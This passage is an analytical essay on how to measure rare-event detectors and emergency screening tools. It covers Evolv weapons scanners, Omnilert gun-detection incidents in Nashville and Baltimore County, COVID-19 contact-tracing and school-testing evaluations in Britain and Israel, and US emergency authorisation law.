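### The New York subway pilot

In July 2024 New York City began a 30-day pilot of Evolv scanners at 20 subway stations. The city announced the pilot after two high-profile shootings, although violent crime in the subway was rare, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). Mayor Eric Adams called the technology "a game-changer" and predicted that every turnstile would eventually be able to detect a gun, CBS News reported.

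The police published the results in October in a four-sentence statement. They had scanned 2,749 riders and found 12 knives and no guns. The scanners gave 118 false alarms, a rate of 4.29%. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports that the police did not say how long each screening took, how many officers the scanners needed or how many riders refused. The city then had no contract with Evolv for the subway.

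The pilot gives a reasonable estimate of the false alarm rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.6% to 5.1%. At the observed rate of about 4.3%, scanning a million riders would produce about 43,000 false alarms. The pilot found no guns in 2,749 scans, which is almost no evidence about whether the scanner can detect them. If one rider in 10,000 carried a gun, a scanner that detected every gun would still find none in that many scans about 76% of the time, and a scanner that could not detect guns would always find none.

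### Measuring a detector of very rare events

Even an excellent detector gives mostly false alarms when almost nobody is armed. The table assumes that the detector never misses a gun, which favours the detector. The base rates are one armed person in 10,000 and one in 180,000. The second is the rate if one pupil in a school of 1,000 brings a gun on one day of a 180-day school year. The 50% false alarm rate comes from a school that turned up the sensitivity of its Evolv scanners, and the 0.1% rate is hypothetical.

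| False alarm rate | Highest possible likelihood ratio | False alarms per gun found, 1 in 10,000 armed | False alarms per gun found, 1 in 180,000 armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5,000 | 90,000 |
| 4.29% (subway pilot) | 23 | 429 | 7,700 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | 180 |

At a false alarm rate of 50%, an alarm can at most double the odds that a person is armed. That rate may still be acceptable if the only response to an alarm is that a guard looks into a bag, and the operator can afford enough guards.

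This problem is worse for camera software, because it examines images all day. Software that checked one frame a second from 7,000 cameras over a ten-hour day would process about 250 million frames, so an error rate of one frame in 100 million would mean two or three false alarms every day. A vendor can therefore quote a tiny error rate per image even if its system sends frequent alerts, so a buyer needs to know the number of alerts per school per month.

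Normal use of a detector does not reveal how many armed people it missed, so it cannot give the detector's sensitivity. The number of guns found depends on sensitivity multiplied by the base rate, so a low count can mean few guns or a poor detector. Searching everyone the detector cleared would reveal the misses but would take too long. If one rider in 10,000 were armed, the police would have to scan 720,000 riders to expect 72 armed ones, and search by hand everyone the scanner cleared. At the subway pilot's pace, this would take about 22 years.

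In a staged test, staff carry inert weapons through the detector among the ordinary public, and the usual operators run it without knowing who the testers are. If the detector catches the weapon on each of 72 passes, its sensitivity is probably at least 95%, by the calculation used for Singapore's first fever scanner trial. Showing a sensitivity of at least 99% takes 367 passes without a miss. TSA already uses covert tests to look for weaknesses in its equipment and procedures.

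For camera software, testers would need to cover the places and lighting in which the cameras operate. Staged tests can overstate a product's detection rate if the testers choose weapons that are easy to detect or the operators know a test is under way. These tests measure only detection, so the false alarm rate has to be measured on real members of the public carrying everyday items such as laptops and water bottles.

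A staged test also helps interpret results from normal use. In 2021 testers ran weapons through the Evolv Express scanner at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio. The scanner detected most guns but only 58% of knives, according to NBC Chicago. If the subway scanners detected the same share of riders' knives, the 12 they found imply that the riders scanned carried about 21, and that the scanners missed about nine. The pilot alone could not have produced this estimate, which is rough because the settings and the knives probably differed.

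### What Evolv told its buyers

By November 2024 Express scanners were in more than 800 schools across 40 states, and schools made up half of Evolv's business, according to the FTC. The agency alleged that Evolv had falsely advertised that Express would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings, beat metal detectors on speed and accuracy, and cut labour costs by 70%.

According to the complaint, in October 2022 a school's scanner missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. After officials raised the sensitivity, half of the scans were false alarms. In 2023 Evolv offered a more sensitive setting meant to detect more knives, but told customers that it would still miss some, that it would give more false alarms, and that they might need more staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts and move harmless items around the scanner by hand, much as they would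 with an ordinary metal detector.

Buyers had seen a report on the stadium test by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, based at the University of Southern Mississippi. Evolv promoted it as the work of a "fully independent third party". According to Ferguson, the FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences. The version released in 2022 had 25 pages. A 52-page version, which included the missed weapons and the 58% figure for knives, became public only because somebody responding to a records request mistakenly sent it to IPVM, the trade publication that also tested the fever cameras.

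Companies have a good reason to keep some of these details private, since a list of the weapons a scanner misses would help an attacker. But an overall detection rate for guns and another for knives reveal much less, and a company can show the full results to a school district in confidence.

Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. A judge signed the order in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) on 5 December 2024. Under the order, the company may make claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or test results only if they are not misleading and it already has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. The order defines this as tests or other evidence that qualified people have produced objectively, using methods their profession accepts.

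Under the order, schools that signed contracts with Evolv between April 2022 and June 2023 could cancel them, but got no refund of what they had already paid. The order excluded schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after installing their first, presumably because these customers had been able to judge the product or knew what they were buying. But a 30-day pilot in a school would reveal false alarms and long queues, and almost nothing about missed guns. The order also sets no minimum detection rate, and it requires Evolv to test its scanners only if it makes claims that need testing.

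### Nashville, January 2025

Nashville's school district signed a two-year, $1 million contract with Omnilert in 2023. On 22 January 2025 a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School, killing 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante and wounding another student before killing himself. Omnilert's software gave no alert before the shooting. Musa reported for CNN that, according to district officials, the shooter was too far from the cameras. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, told Gizmodo that the gun was not visible and that this was "not a case of the firearm not being recognized by the system". The software did flag the guns of police officers who arrived afterwards.

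Fraser's distinction between a fault in the software and the limits of what the cameras see matters more to an engineer than to a school, which bought the system to find armed people. Sensitivity can be high for guns in clear view of a camera but low for guns in the building, and only the second figure measures how much protection the school has bought. Fever scanners raised the same problem.

In May 2026 a student injured in the attack sued Omnilert and the company that installed and maintained the system. The student argues that Omnilert failed to disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and weapon visibility limit the system, according to Matthews. Omnilert had marketed the system as able to detect guns "before a shot is fired" and as having "unparalleled reliability", according to Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

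### Baltimore County, October 2025

Baltimore County, Maryland, introduced Omnilert in 2023 and had connected it to more than 7,000 cameras in all its schools by spring 2024. When the district bought the system, Omnilert said it could identify and verify a gun threat and start responses such as locking doors and notifying police, all within seconds.

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice, eating crisps. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times:

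| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two district safety officials and a police department representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Officers pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him, he told The Baltimore Banner. They found a Doritos bag. Police said the officers had responded appropriately to the information they had. That defence has some force, but the information was badly incomplete. The officers were looking for an armed person, although the district's safety staff had seen the picture 17 minutes earlier and ruled out a weapon.

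The software had put the probability of a gun at 90%, according to a later lawsuit, and Omnilert's monitoring staff agreed that the object looked like one. An Omnilert spokesman said it still looked like a gun to most people who knew it wasn't. The police showed the image to Allen, who said it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert would not publish the image, citing its privacy policy, so nobody else can judge. The monitoring staff saw the same image as the software, with the suspicious object enlarged, so whatever misled the software could easily mislead them too.

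Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated and, according to Matthews, attributed the alert to the combination of the student's hand movements, the object's position and its reflections. The investigators also found that a user who enlarged the image or watched the video on a phone could overlook the cancellation message, and that school procedures let staff pass cancelled alerts to the police as active threats. Allen is Black, and his grandfather suspected that racial bias had played a part. The inspector general's report rejected this, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, but the grandfather told The Baltimore Banner that he still believed it. One incident cannot show whether the software flags Black students more often. That would require comparing alert rates across many students, or staged tests in which people of different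 races hold the same objects.

The investigators also published the closest thing to a public performance record for the system. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software first flagged. Of the alerts it forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required the district to notify the police. If both figures describe the same alerts, fewer than four in 10,000 flagged objects required a call to the police. The students' lawsuit describes more than 99% of alerts as false positives, but some of those alerts showed replica guns or other objects that deserved a closer look.

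These figures show why human review matters. If the district had sent armed officers to every alert Omnilert forwarded, more than 99 of every 100 responses would have been unnecessary. At Kenwood, reviewers reached the right answer within two minutes, but the armed response went ahead because the principal also had the alert. An operational test therefore has to treat the staff who receive alerts, and the way they receive them, as part of the tool. Running a few staged alerts through the whole chain, including some that reviewers cancel, could have exposed the fault before a real alert did.

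Charles County, also in Maryland, sends Omnilert alerts only to its security team. Its safety director, Jason Stoddard, told The Baltimore Banner that "principals are not security experts" and that his district had had no false positives. He probably doesn't count toy weapons as false positives, since he also described contacting parents when the system flagged children playing with them. But his team could resolve such cases with a phone call.

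Baltimore County promised annual reminders about the alert procedure and told principals to take concerns to the district's safety or school directors. Four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual school and police officials on 17 November 2026. They want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using Gun Detect or similar systems without adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff, according to Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*. Omnilert has maintained that the system operated as designed.

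### Who tested, who paid and what buyers saw

| | Explosives portals | Evolv Express | Omnilert Gun Detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before wide use | TSA, on earlier models in airports and later ones in the laboratory | A university centre, with Evolv's alleged involvement | No outside accuracy test that Omnilert or either district appears to have published |
| Who paid for the equipment | The federal government | School districts, stadiums, hospitals and others | Nashville, $1 million over two years; Baltimore County, $2.6 million over three |
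| What buyers saw | Test results suggesting poor reliability | Marketing claims and the shorter version of the test report | Marketing claims; the districts have not said what else they saw |

Baltimore County's figure comes from The Baltimore Banner, which reported that the contract ends in 2027. The inspector general found that the district had allocated $560,000 a year to monitoring, about $5 per student.

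TSA installed the portals despite its own laboratory's test results. A school district has no laboratory or test results of its own, so it depends on what the vendor chooses to show. A state could do the testing once for all its districts. Maryland is conducting a two-year evaluation of school weapon security, with recommendations due in December 2026. For the second year, the Maryland Center for School Safety (2025) planned to draw on first-year data, available research, and information from vendors and security experts. Staged tests in a handful of schools would add detection rates, which these sources are unlikely to contain.

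### Deterrence and prevention

New York said the scanners were meant to deter violence, and the scanners would find no guns if people left them at home because of the scanning. But a poor detector would also find none, as with fever checks at airports. The pilot scanned about 92 people a day in a system with millions of daily riders, so few people planning to carry a gun could have expected to be scanned.

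The police could test whether scanners deter crime by choosing at random which stations get them on which days and comparing assaults and weapon arrests with those at the other stations. The comparison stations would need the same number of extra officers, because otherwise the result would mix the effect of the scanners with that of a visible police presence. Deterrence is less plausible for camera software, since the cameras were already there and the software is invisible, although a district can publicise it.

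This kind of test cannot measure whether a detector prevents school shootings. Omnilert says that more than 600 schools use its software. Suppose, for illustration only, that one school in 1,000 has a shooting in a given year. Those schools would have about one shooting every 20 months without the software, and one every 40 months if it prevented half of them. Telling these two rates apart would take around 20 years of records.

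Supporters can fairly reply that a school cannot wait 20 years, and that a single prevented shooting would outweigh many false alarms. Baltimore County officials showed a county councilman examples in which, he said, Omnilert had helped "prevent bad outcomes", but they have not published the details. False alarms can also be deadly, because each armed response to one carries a small risk that an officer shoots a child. A district can use its own records to measure how often those responses happen, and drills to measure how many seconds of warning the software gives.

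## Emergency programmes that measured their own effect

Three programmes from the COVID-19 pandemic collected evidence, although officials who buy screening tools in an emergency often argue that they have no time to do so: a contact-tracing app in England and Wales, phone tracking by Israel's security service, and a randomised trial of daily testing in English schools. The first two used time spent close to somebody who had tested positive as a proxy for infection, a different signal from the one the fever scanners used.

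### The NHS app before launch

The NHS COVID-19 app used Bluetooth to exchange anonymous codes between nearby phones and estimated their distance from the strength of the signal. When a user tested positive, the app could alert people who had recently spent time nearby and ask them to isolate. Christophe Fraser, the Oxford epidemiologist whose team advised on the app, had estimated that about half of infections came from people who had no symptoms when they passed on the virus, so tracing had to be fast. *Witness statement of Professor Christophe Fraser* (Fraser, 2025) gives this history.

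The NHS trialled the first version of its contact-tracing app on the Isle of Wight in May 2020. More than 54,000 people, 38% of the island, downloaded it. Between 6 and 28 May, 1,524 users reported symptoms and the app alerted 1,188 contacts, while human tracers handled 160 cases and alerted 163 people. The reproduction number R, the average number of people each infected person infects, fell from 1.3 to 0.5, according to the review *Effectiveness of testing, contact tracing and isolation interventions among the general population*. The island went from the third-highest R among local authorities to the 12th-lowest.

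The island's result is hard to attribute to the app because wider testing and human tracing arrived at the same time. Fraser says that, to his knowledge, nobody in the app team could see the data the app generated. R estimates also fluctuate when cases are few, so an area near the top of the ranking would probably have dropped back somewhat anyway. The researchers compared the island with a weighted mix of other areas that had matched its earlier R, and the difference was statistically significant only from 15 to 26 May.

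Gould and Bailie (2020) reported in *NHS COVID 19 app*, a memo to ministers dated 15 June, that in field tests the app detected 69% of contacts on Android phones and 4% on iPhones. Because of a fault, iPhones could send their own codes but not receive those of other phones. About half of British smartphones were iPhones, so the app would have registered little more than a third of contacts. A rival version, built on software from Google and Apple, detected 99% on both kinds of phone. However, it did not estimate distance, and it rounded durations, so it usually logged a contact of 12 or 13 minutes as 15. Both limitations matter when a risky contact is defined as 15 minutes within two metres.

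Gould and Bailie concluded that neither version was ready, and three days later the government switched to the Google and Apple design. Many countries were finding such problems only after releasing an app to the whole population, according to the UK government's *Next phase of NHS coronavirus (COVID-19) app announced*. In August the team tried the new version in Newham, a diverse London borough. *Witness statement of Simon Thompson* (Thompson, 2025) lists the barriers to downloading it that the team found there: people had not heard of the app, doubted its privacy protections or distrusted the government.

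The app launched on 24 September, about 12 weeks later than Gould and Bailie had expected the original version to launch. Fraser thinks the failed version itself caused little delay, because work on its replacement had started in May. He also thinks that launching even a few weeks earlier, while infections were low, would have brought a substantial benefit. Of the £10.8 million spent on the first stage of development, about £4 million went on work specific to the abandoned version, according to Digital Health's *Total cost of NHS contact-tracing app set to top £35 million* (2020).

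### How many infections did the app prevent?

Gould and Bailie had warned that the new design would be hard to evaluate because users' contact records stayed on their phones. So the team had each phone send a small anonymous packet of data to a central server every day. Google, Apple and Britain's privacy regulator all approved the data collection, according to *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023). The packets let researchers count alerts and positive tests, and see whether a user who tested positive had recently received an alert.

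The researchers therefore had data on the cleared group. About 6% of the people alerted in the first three months later reported a positive test. Over the first year, the odds of testing positive were usually more than three times as high for recently alerted users as for other users. Hardly any airport programme could make this comparison. The FDA wanted similar data on the Tiger Tech armband, but no results appear to be public.

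Chris Wymant, Luca Ferretti and colleagues published the main evaluation in *Nature* in 2021. It covers the period up to the end of December 2020 and uses two methods. The first is a model, which multiplies five numbers:

cases averted = alerts × share of alerted people who are infected × share of their infectious period still to come × reduction in risky contacts × size of the chain of infections each would have started

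In the second method, the researchers matched neighbouring areas that had similar case numbers before the launch, and checked whether the area with more app users went on to have fewer cases.

| | Model | Matched neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Cases averted | 284,000 (108,000–450,000) | 594,000 (317,000–914,000) |
| Deaths averted | 4,200 | 8,700 |
| Fall in cases per extra percentage point of app users, first month | 0.33% | 1.09% |
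| The same, after the app became more sensitive | 0.93% | 2.86% |

According to *Impact of NHS COVID 19 app* (Kendall, 2021), the autumn wave would have been between 5% and 48% worse without the app, based on the 1.9 million cases the country recorded in the period. Computer Weekly's *NHS Covid-19 app alerts 1.7 million contacts* was less careful, reporting the higher of two estimates, 600,000 cases prevented.

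The model's estimate depends heavily on its last factor, the size of the chain of infections each infected person would have started. If 6% of 1.7 million alerts reached infected people, the model credits the app with preventing 2.8 cases for each of those 102,000 people. Suppose the alert arrived halfway through the infectious period and the person then cut risky contacts by 60%, the researchers' central assumption. The alert would prevent 30% of the chain, so chains would have to average about nine cases. That is possible in a growing epidemic, but nobody observed these chains, and there was little data on how far people followed the app's advice. The range around the estimate reflects changes in the assumptions, so it is not a confidence interval in the usual sense.

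The matched comparison does not require these assumptions, but people who install a health app may also be more careful in other ways, and matching on past cases removes only part of that difference. Whether its higher figure reflects this remaining difference or real benefits that the model omits, such as users avoiding crowds so as not to receive an alert, cannot be determined from the data.

On 29 October the developers lowered the level of risk that triggered an alert, which happened to provide a test of the app's effect. Alerts per case rose 2.9-fold, and the estimated effect rose 2.4- to 2.8-fold. In the model this rise is almost automatic, because cases averted are proportional to alerts. The matched comparison doesn't use the number of alerts, so the rise in its estimate is evidence that the app was responsible. That evidence isn't conclusive, because the first month's estimate of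 1.09% has an interval from 0.04% to 2.14%, and England went into lockdown a week after the change.

Kendall and colleagues estimate that the app averted about 1 million cases (450,000 to 1.4 million) over its whole first year. They used only the model for this estimate because renewed travel between areas and local differences in immunity prevented them from extending the matched comparison. The evaluators also had ties to the app. Fraser's team had proposed it, and the first-year paper has co-authors from its developer, Zühlke, and from the government's health security agency. Fraser defends the arrangement by arguing that only people working with the data system could have done the analysis rigorously, and that the team relied on peer review for scrutiny.

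The app cost £35 million in 2020–21, out of about £13.5 billion spent on Test and Trace, according to Full Fact's *Test and Trace app cost much less than £37 billion*. That is roughly £120 per case averted using the model's estimate, or £60 using the other estimate. Neither figure includes the burden on the 94% of alerted people who never reported a positive test, many of whom stayed at home for days.

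Few other countries can make even this rough calculation. Fraser writes that most contact-tracing apps were either not evaluated or evaluated in too limited a way to show whether they were useful, partly because privacy dominated their design. In Britain, an ethics board had set out six principles, one of which was that there should be good reason to expect an effect, and evaluation was the priority for Fraser's team from September 2020.

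### Phone tracking in Israel

On 15 March 2020 Israel's government authorised its domestic security service, the Shin Bet, to use phone data to find anyone who had been within two metres of a COVID-19 patient for at least 15 minutes. The Ministry of Health ordered these people to quarantine. Unlike the NHS app, the system did not require consent.

According to the first official figures, phone tracking had found 4,089 cases in Israel by 10 May, about a third of the national total (Kabir, 2020, *Spy Agency's Phone Surveillance Detected a Third of Israel's Covid-19 Cases*). This share means little without the number of people quarantined, because an agency can raise it by quarantining more people.

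Staff of the State Comptroller, Israel's public auditor, examined the security service's tracking between early July and mid-August 2020, while it was running. The Comptroller's *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies* reports that by 3 August the service had traced the contacts of 43,250 patients and identified 499,577 people, of whom 17,719 (3.5%) tested positive. By comparison, about 24% of the contacts identified by interviewing patients tested positive.

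The Shin Bet replied that its figure had since risen to 4.6%. The health ministry calculated 7.3% for the second round of tracking, after adjusting for family members and duplicates. The comparison with interviews also puts tracking at a disadvantage, because people asked to list their contacts name their families first, and family members are the most likely to catch the virus. The NHS app's 6% was close to what British human tracers found for contacts outside the household, so a rate of about 5% may be normal for strangers and acquaintances.

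The State Comptroller of Israel's *Epidemiological Studies to Break the Chain of Transmission* reports that in July and August phone tracking located three times as many contacts as interviews did, and that only about 7% of contacts were found by both. So for every 100 contacts that interviewers found, 24 of whom were infected, phone tracking found 300, of whom between 10 and 22 were infected. Phone tracking therefore found many infections that interviewers would have missed, but it sent far more people into quarantine for each infection it found.

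Auditors also found other problems with the interviews. Of 76 they checked in the Jerusalem district, about 64% began four or more days after the positive test, although tracing works best within 24 to 48 hours. In 22, the patient named only family members or nobody at all. By late January 2021, interviews and tracking together had identified 48% of Israel's 598,207 confirmed cases as contacts before they tested positive, according to a later report by the State Comptroller of Israel (2021).

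Appeals gave a second measure of error. The ministry accepted about 62% of the objections to quarantine orders that its call centres received between 1 July and 26 August, rejected 13%, and closed the rest for other reasons. The share of all orders that were wrong may have been lower, because people who knew they had been at home alone had the most reason to appeal. The figure also does not separate orders based on phone tracking from those based on interviews. Even so, 62% is a high rate for a system that confines people to their homes.

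The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the tracking could continue only under a law passed by parliament, according to *Best Practice Guidance for Digital Contact Tracing Apps*. Parliament passed one that July. All Israel News' *Abuse of power?* reports that when the court returned to the subject, it put the number of people wrongly quarantined at about 400,000, and Justice Isaac Amit rebuked the security service. That figure must be narrower than a count of uninfected contacts, because there were already about 482,000 of those by August 2020. In March 2021 the court restricted the tracking to patients who refused to cooperate with interviewers or reported no contacts. This is close to the comptroller's advice to use the tracking alongside thorough interviews.

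The audit took about six weeks. It was possible because the health ministry held both the list of contacts and everyone's test results, and because the comptroller had the legal power to inspect a secret service. It also recorded four breaches of the privacy rules, disruption to one of the service's departments, and some exposure of the service's methods, none of which an accuracy figure would show. It did not measure whether the tracking slowed the epidemic, which would have required a comparison with places or weeks without tracking.

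About a year later, according to Ynet News' *Comptroller says Shin Bet phone tracking 'not efficient'*, the comptroller, Matanyahu Englman, opposed a plan to revive the tracking and again cited 3.5%, the lowest of the three estimates. That figure may have been out of date by then.

### Daily testing in English schools

In spring 2021, pupils in England who had been in close contact with an infected classmate had to isolate at home. Bernadette Young and colleagues tested whether a rapid test each morning could replace isolation, and published the result in *The Lancet* that year. They randomly assigned 201 secondary schools and colleges, 99 to isolation and 102 to daily testing, according to *Study-design in pandemics*. Schools joined between 19 April and 10 May, and the trial ended on 27 June.

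*Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses*, a review of trials, describes a procedure for testing contacts at school. Contacts swabbed their own noses under supervision on arrival and attended lessons if they tested negative, but still had to isolate after school and at weekends. These restrictions ended after five negative tests over seven days. Anyone who tested positive had to isolate for ten days, and a new round of contact tracing began.

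The trial was designed to determine whether daily testing was "non-inferior", meaning that it would not increase infections by more than a margin set in advance, in this case 50%. Young and colleagues found that the rate of symptomatic infection in the testing schools was 0.96 times the rate in the others (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.22). The upper end of that interval is a 22% increase, well inside the margin. Absences related to COVID-19 were about 20% lower in the testing schools, but the confidence interval included no difference.

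Only 42% of the contacts in the testing schools took part, and the rest could isolate as before. This weakens the evidence, because low take-up makes the two groups more alike, which helps a trial designed to show similarity reach that result. As a rough guide, if the effect grows in proportion to take-up, a 22% increase at 42% take-up corresponds to about 52% at full take-up, which is just outside the margin. The evidence for making daily testing universal across a school system is therefore somewhat weaker than the main result implies. Infection rates were also fairly low that spring, and 39 of the 201 schools did not participate actively.

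Still, no airport programme produced outcome evidence of this kind. The researchers had a fair comparison group and counted infections in everyone at the schools, including people the daily tests had missed. They did not have to pay for most of the counting because national records already held the results of routine PCR tests on staff and pupils. These records also let them include most of the inactive schools. The extra costs were mainly the rapid tests and a funded study worker at each school. Schools already knew how to do the testing because they were testing pupils every week.

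A second British trial, in the general population, reached the same conclusion, and *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK* rates both as high quality. On 16 August 2021, seven weeks after the schools trial ended, national advice changed to let fully vaccinated contacts and contacts aged 16 to 18 take a test instead of isolating. This went further than the schools trial, which had studied daily testing.

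### Should research standards drop in an emergency?

In *Against pandemic research exceptionalism*, published in *Science* in April 2020, the ethicists Alex John London and Jonathan Kimmelman argued against the view that some evidence now, even if flawed, is better than good evidence later. They objected that poor studies use up the same scarce patients and staff as good ones and leave the question open. More than 18 North American trials, with over 75,000 patients planned, were testing versions of one drug treatment, hydroxychloroquine, while other ideas waited.

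*Back to WHAT?* lists five conditions proposed for research in a crisis. A study should address an important gap, have a rigorous design, follow an analysis plan fixed in advance, report its results fully and promptly, and be able to finish while the answer is still useful. The people who proposed these conditions also wanted regulators to withhold emergency authorisation from unproven interventions and direct patients to trials instead, according to an extract in barnoldlaw's *Panics, Crises and Health Research Ethics* (2020).

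The best argument against requiring a trial first is the harm caused by waiting. If infections double every week, a ten-week trial ends with about 1,000 times as many weekly infections as when it began. Requiring the trial first therefore means, in practice, going without the measure for that wave. Research can also take nurses and laboratories away from patients, and *Adapting research ethics for global health crises* found that, under pandemic guidelines, research should never impede the emergency response. For some tools, good outcome evidence is also hard to get before a national launch. The Isle of Wight trial could not separate the app's effect from the effects of the wider testing and human tracing that began at the same time. If London and Kimmelman's rule on authorisation applied to apps, it could therefore have prevented the NHS app's launch in September 2020.

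This reply is right about the order of events, and a government may sometimes have to act before it has outcome evidence. But the argument depends on the measure working. A ten-week delay can lead to many deaths if the tool is useful and does no harm if it is useless, and nobody can tell which applies without some evidence. The reply is also no reason to skip accuracy tests or to stop measuring after launch. The test that exposed the iPhone fault needed phones and people to carry them, and the daily data packets did not take nurses away from patients.

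A harder objection is that all three programmes had advantages that are missing in the first weeks of an outbreak. Britain and Israel had mass testing and central records of the results when these evaluations ran. Airports that set up checks in January 2020 had neither, and could not have tested thousands of cleared passengers. Brett-Major, Schnaubelt and colleagues (2020), in *Advanced Preparation Makes Research in Emergencies and Isolation Care Possible*, argue that the best time to start research on an emergency is before it happens, and that starting quickly during one depends on existing resources and clear scientific aims. An airport could prepare by deciding beforehand which passengers it will test once kits arrive, and keeping their contact details until then.

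## What the law requires before emergency use

No law described below requires an airport to make that kind of plan. Four sets of rules do govern screening tools that officials want to use before the usual evidence exists: the US law on emergency authorisation, the International Health Regulations, the EU's AI Act, and a White House memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI. Each covers some of the tools described so far.

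### Emergency authorisation in the United States

Section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows the US health secretary to authorise "a drug, device, or biological product" for an emergency, according to the U.S. Code's *Authorization For Medical Products For Use In Emergencies*. Congress extended the power from military emergencies to domestic and public health emergencies in 2004, according to an amendment note in the U.S. Code's *Emergency use of medical products*. In the COVID-19 pandemic it worked in three steps:

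1. On 4 February 2020 the secretary determined that the virus was a public health emergency with the potential to affect national security or Americans' health.
2. On 24 March the secretary declared that the circumstances justified the emergency use of medical devices.
3. Companies applied, and the FDA decided on each product.

The FDA has to reach four conclusions about a product, which the FDA set out in its letter on the Tiger Tech armband:

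- The virus, or other threat, can cause a serious or life-threatening disease.
- Given all the scientific evidence available, it is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective".
- The known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks.
- No adequate, approved and available alternative exists.

A new drug normally needs "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled studies. The riskiest devices need a reasonable assurance that they are safe and effective. Many others, including fever cameras, need only clearance, which requires the company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The emergency standard, "may be effective", calls for less evidence than the normal effectiveness standard, according to 2017 FDA guidance quoted by Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021). The law doesn't specify how much less,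 so the agency judges each case.

The armband shows how broadly the FDA can interpret the phrase. The agency concluded that the armband may be effective "at preventing exposure to and spread of" the virus. The two studies behind that conclusion compared the armband's lights with PCR results, and neither measured spread. The FDA therefore accepted evidence of accuracy as grounds for believing that the armband might reduce harm.

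The fourth criterion is also easy to meet if the FDA describes the use narrowly. The FDA looked for an approved or cleared device that prevents spread by identifying certain biomarkers in people without symptoms, and found none. A product with only emergency authorisation does not count as an approved alternative, however good it is.

An authorisation ends when the secretary's declaration ends. The FDA can revoke it earlier if the product no longer meets the criteria or if revocation would protect public health or safety. The declaration for COVID-19 devices will end in December 2026, after six years and nine months.

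### The antibody tests of 2020

Antibody tests look for signs of past infection in the blood. On 16 March 2020 the FDA allowed companies to sell them without emergency authorisation, as long as the companies had validated their tests and notified the agency. PCR tests still needed authorisation, according to *FDA Tightens the Rules for Antibody (Serology) Test Manufacturers* (2020), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

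The FDA's first reason was that antibody tests "are less complex than molecular tests" such as PCR, according to Mintz's *Rough Seas for COVID-19 Serology Tests Lead to Course Correction by FDA* (2020). When the agency changed course, two senior officials, Shah and Shuren (2020), gave a fuller defence in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*. They explained that the tests were not meant to diagnose a current infection, so an error mattered less, and that early tests could show how many people had been infected and whether they were immune. The FDA also intended only certified laboratories to use the tests.

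By 7 April more than 70 developers had notified the FDA that they had a validated test and were not seeking authorisation, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDA Updates Antibody Test Policy*. Some sellers falsely claimed FDA approval, and others offered their tests for diagnosis or for use at home. Government laboratories had begun checking the kits independently. According to Shah and Shuren, a "concerning number" of commercial tests were performing poorly or being promoted inappropriately.

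On 4 May the FDA reversed the policy. Commercial manufacturers now had ten business days to request authorisation and submit their validation data, and the agency recommended minimum levels of sensitivity and specificity. Laboratories that developed their own tests could still use them without authorisation. The FDA threatened to name companies that missed the deadline, and later in May it published a list of tests that it expected sellers to stop marketing, according to *FDA Provides Promised Transparency for Antibody Tests* (River Cities' Reader, 2020), a reprint of the agency's announcement.

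The officials presented the reversal as a response to new data. They wrote that the balance of risks and benefits had shifted because the FDA had by then authorised 12 antibody tests and was reviewing more than 200. Mintz attributes the reversal to criticism from the public and Congress. Both probably played a part, since the poor results gave the critics their best argument.

The officials did not discuss a weakness in the original policy. When infection is rare, inaccurate tests can badly overstate how many people have been infected. Suppose 1% of a city has had the virus, and a test detects 90% of past infections and correctly clears 95% of everyone else. In a survey, 5.9% of people would test positive, nearly six times the true figure. Researchers can correct for this only if they know the test's specificity accurately, and the tests on the market in March lacked independent specificity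 figures.

Individual results have the same problem, as Shah and Shuren acknowledged. If 5% of people have had the virus, the same test gives 45 correct positives and about 48 false ones per 1,000 people. The officials suggested that some people might need two tests. A second, different test would raise the share of positive results that are correct from 49% to about 94%, if the two tests' errors are unrelated.

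The FDA corrected this policy in seven weeks, whereas its waiver for fever cameras lasted more than three and a half years. Demand for antibody tests and pressure from Congress explain part of the difference. The agency also had better information about the tests. Their makers had to notify it, so it knew which companies to give a deadline, and a government laboratory could test their products. The agency had excused camera sellers from registering and never asked them to apply.

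### Article 43 and international travellers

The International Health Regulations are the WHO agreement that governs what countries may do to international travellers during an outbreak. Article 23 allows a country to ask travellers about their journey and give them a non-invasive medical examination, provided it is the least intrusive one that would achieve the public health objective. Thermal imaging is non-invasive under the agreement's definitions, so a fever check is usually lawful even if the WHO advises against it, as it did for Nipah in January 2026.

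A scanner that misses most infected travellers arguably does not "achieve" any objective, but no court or WHO body routinely rules on that question.

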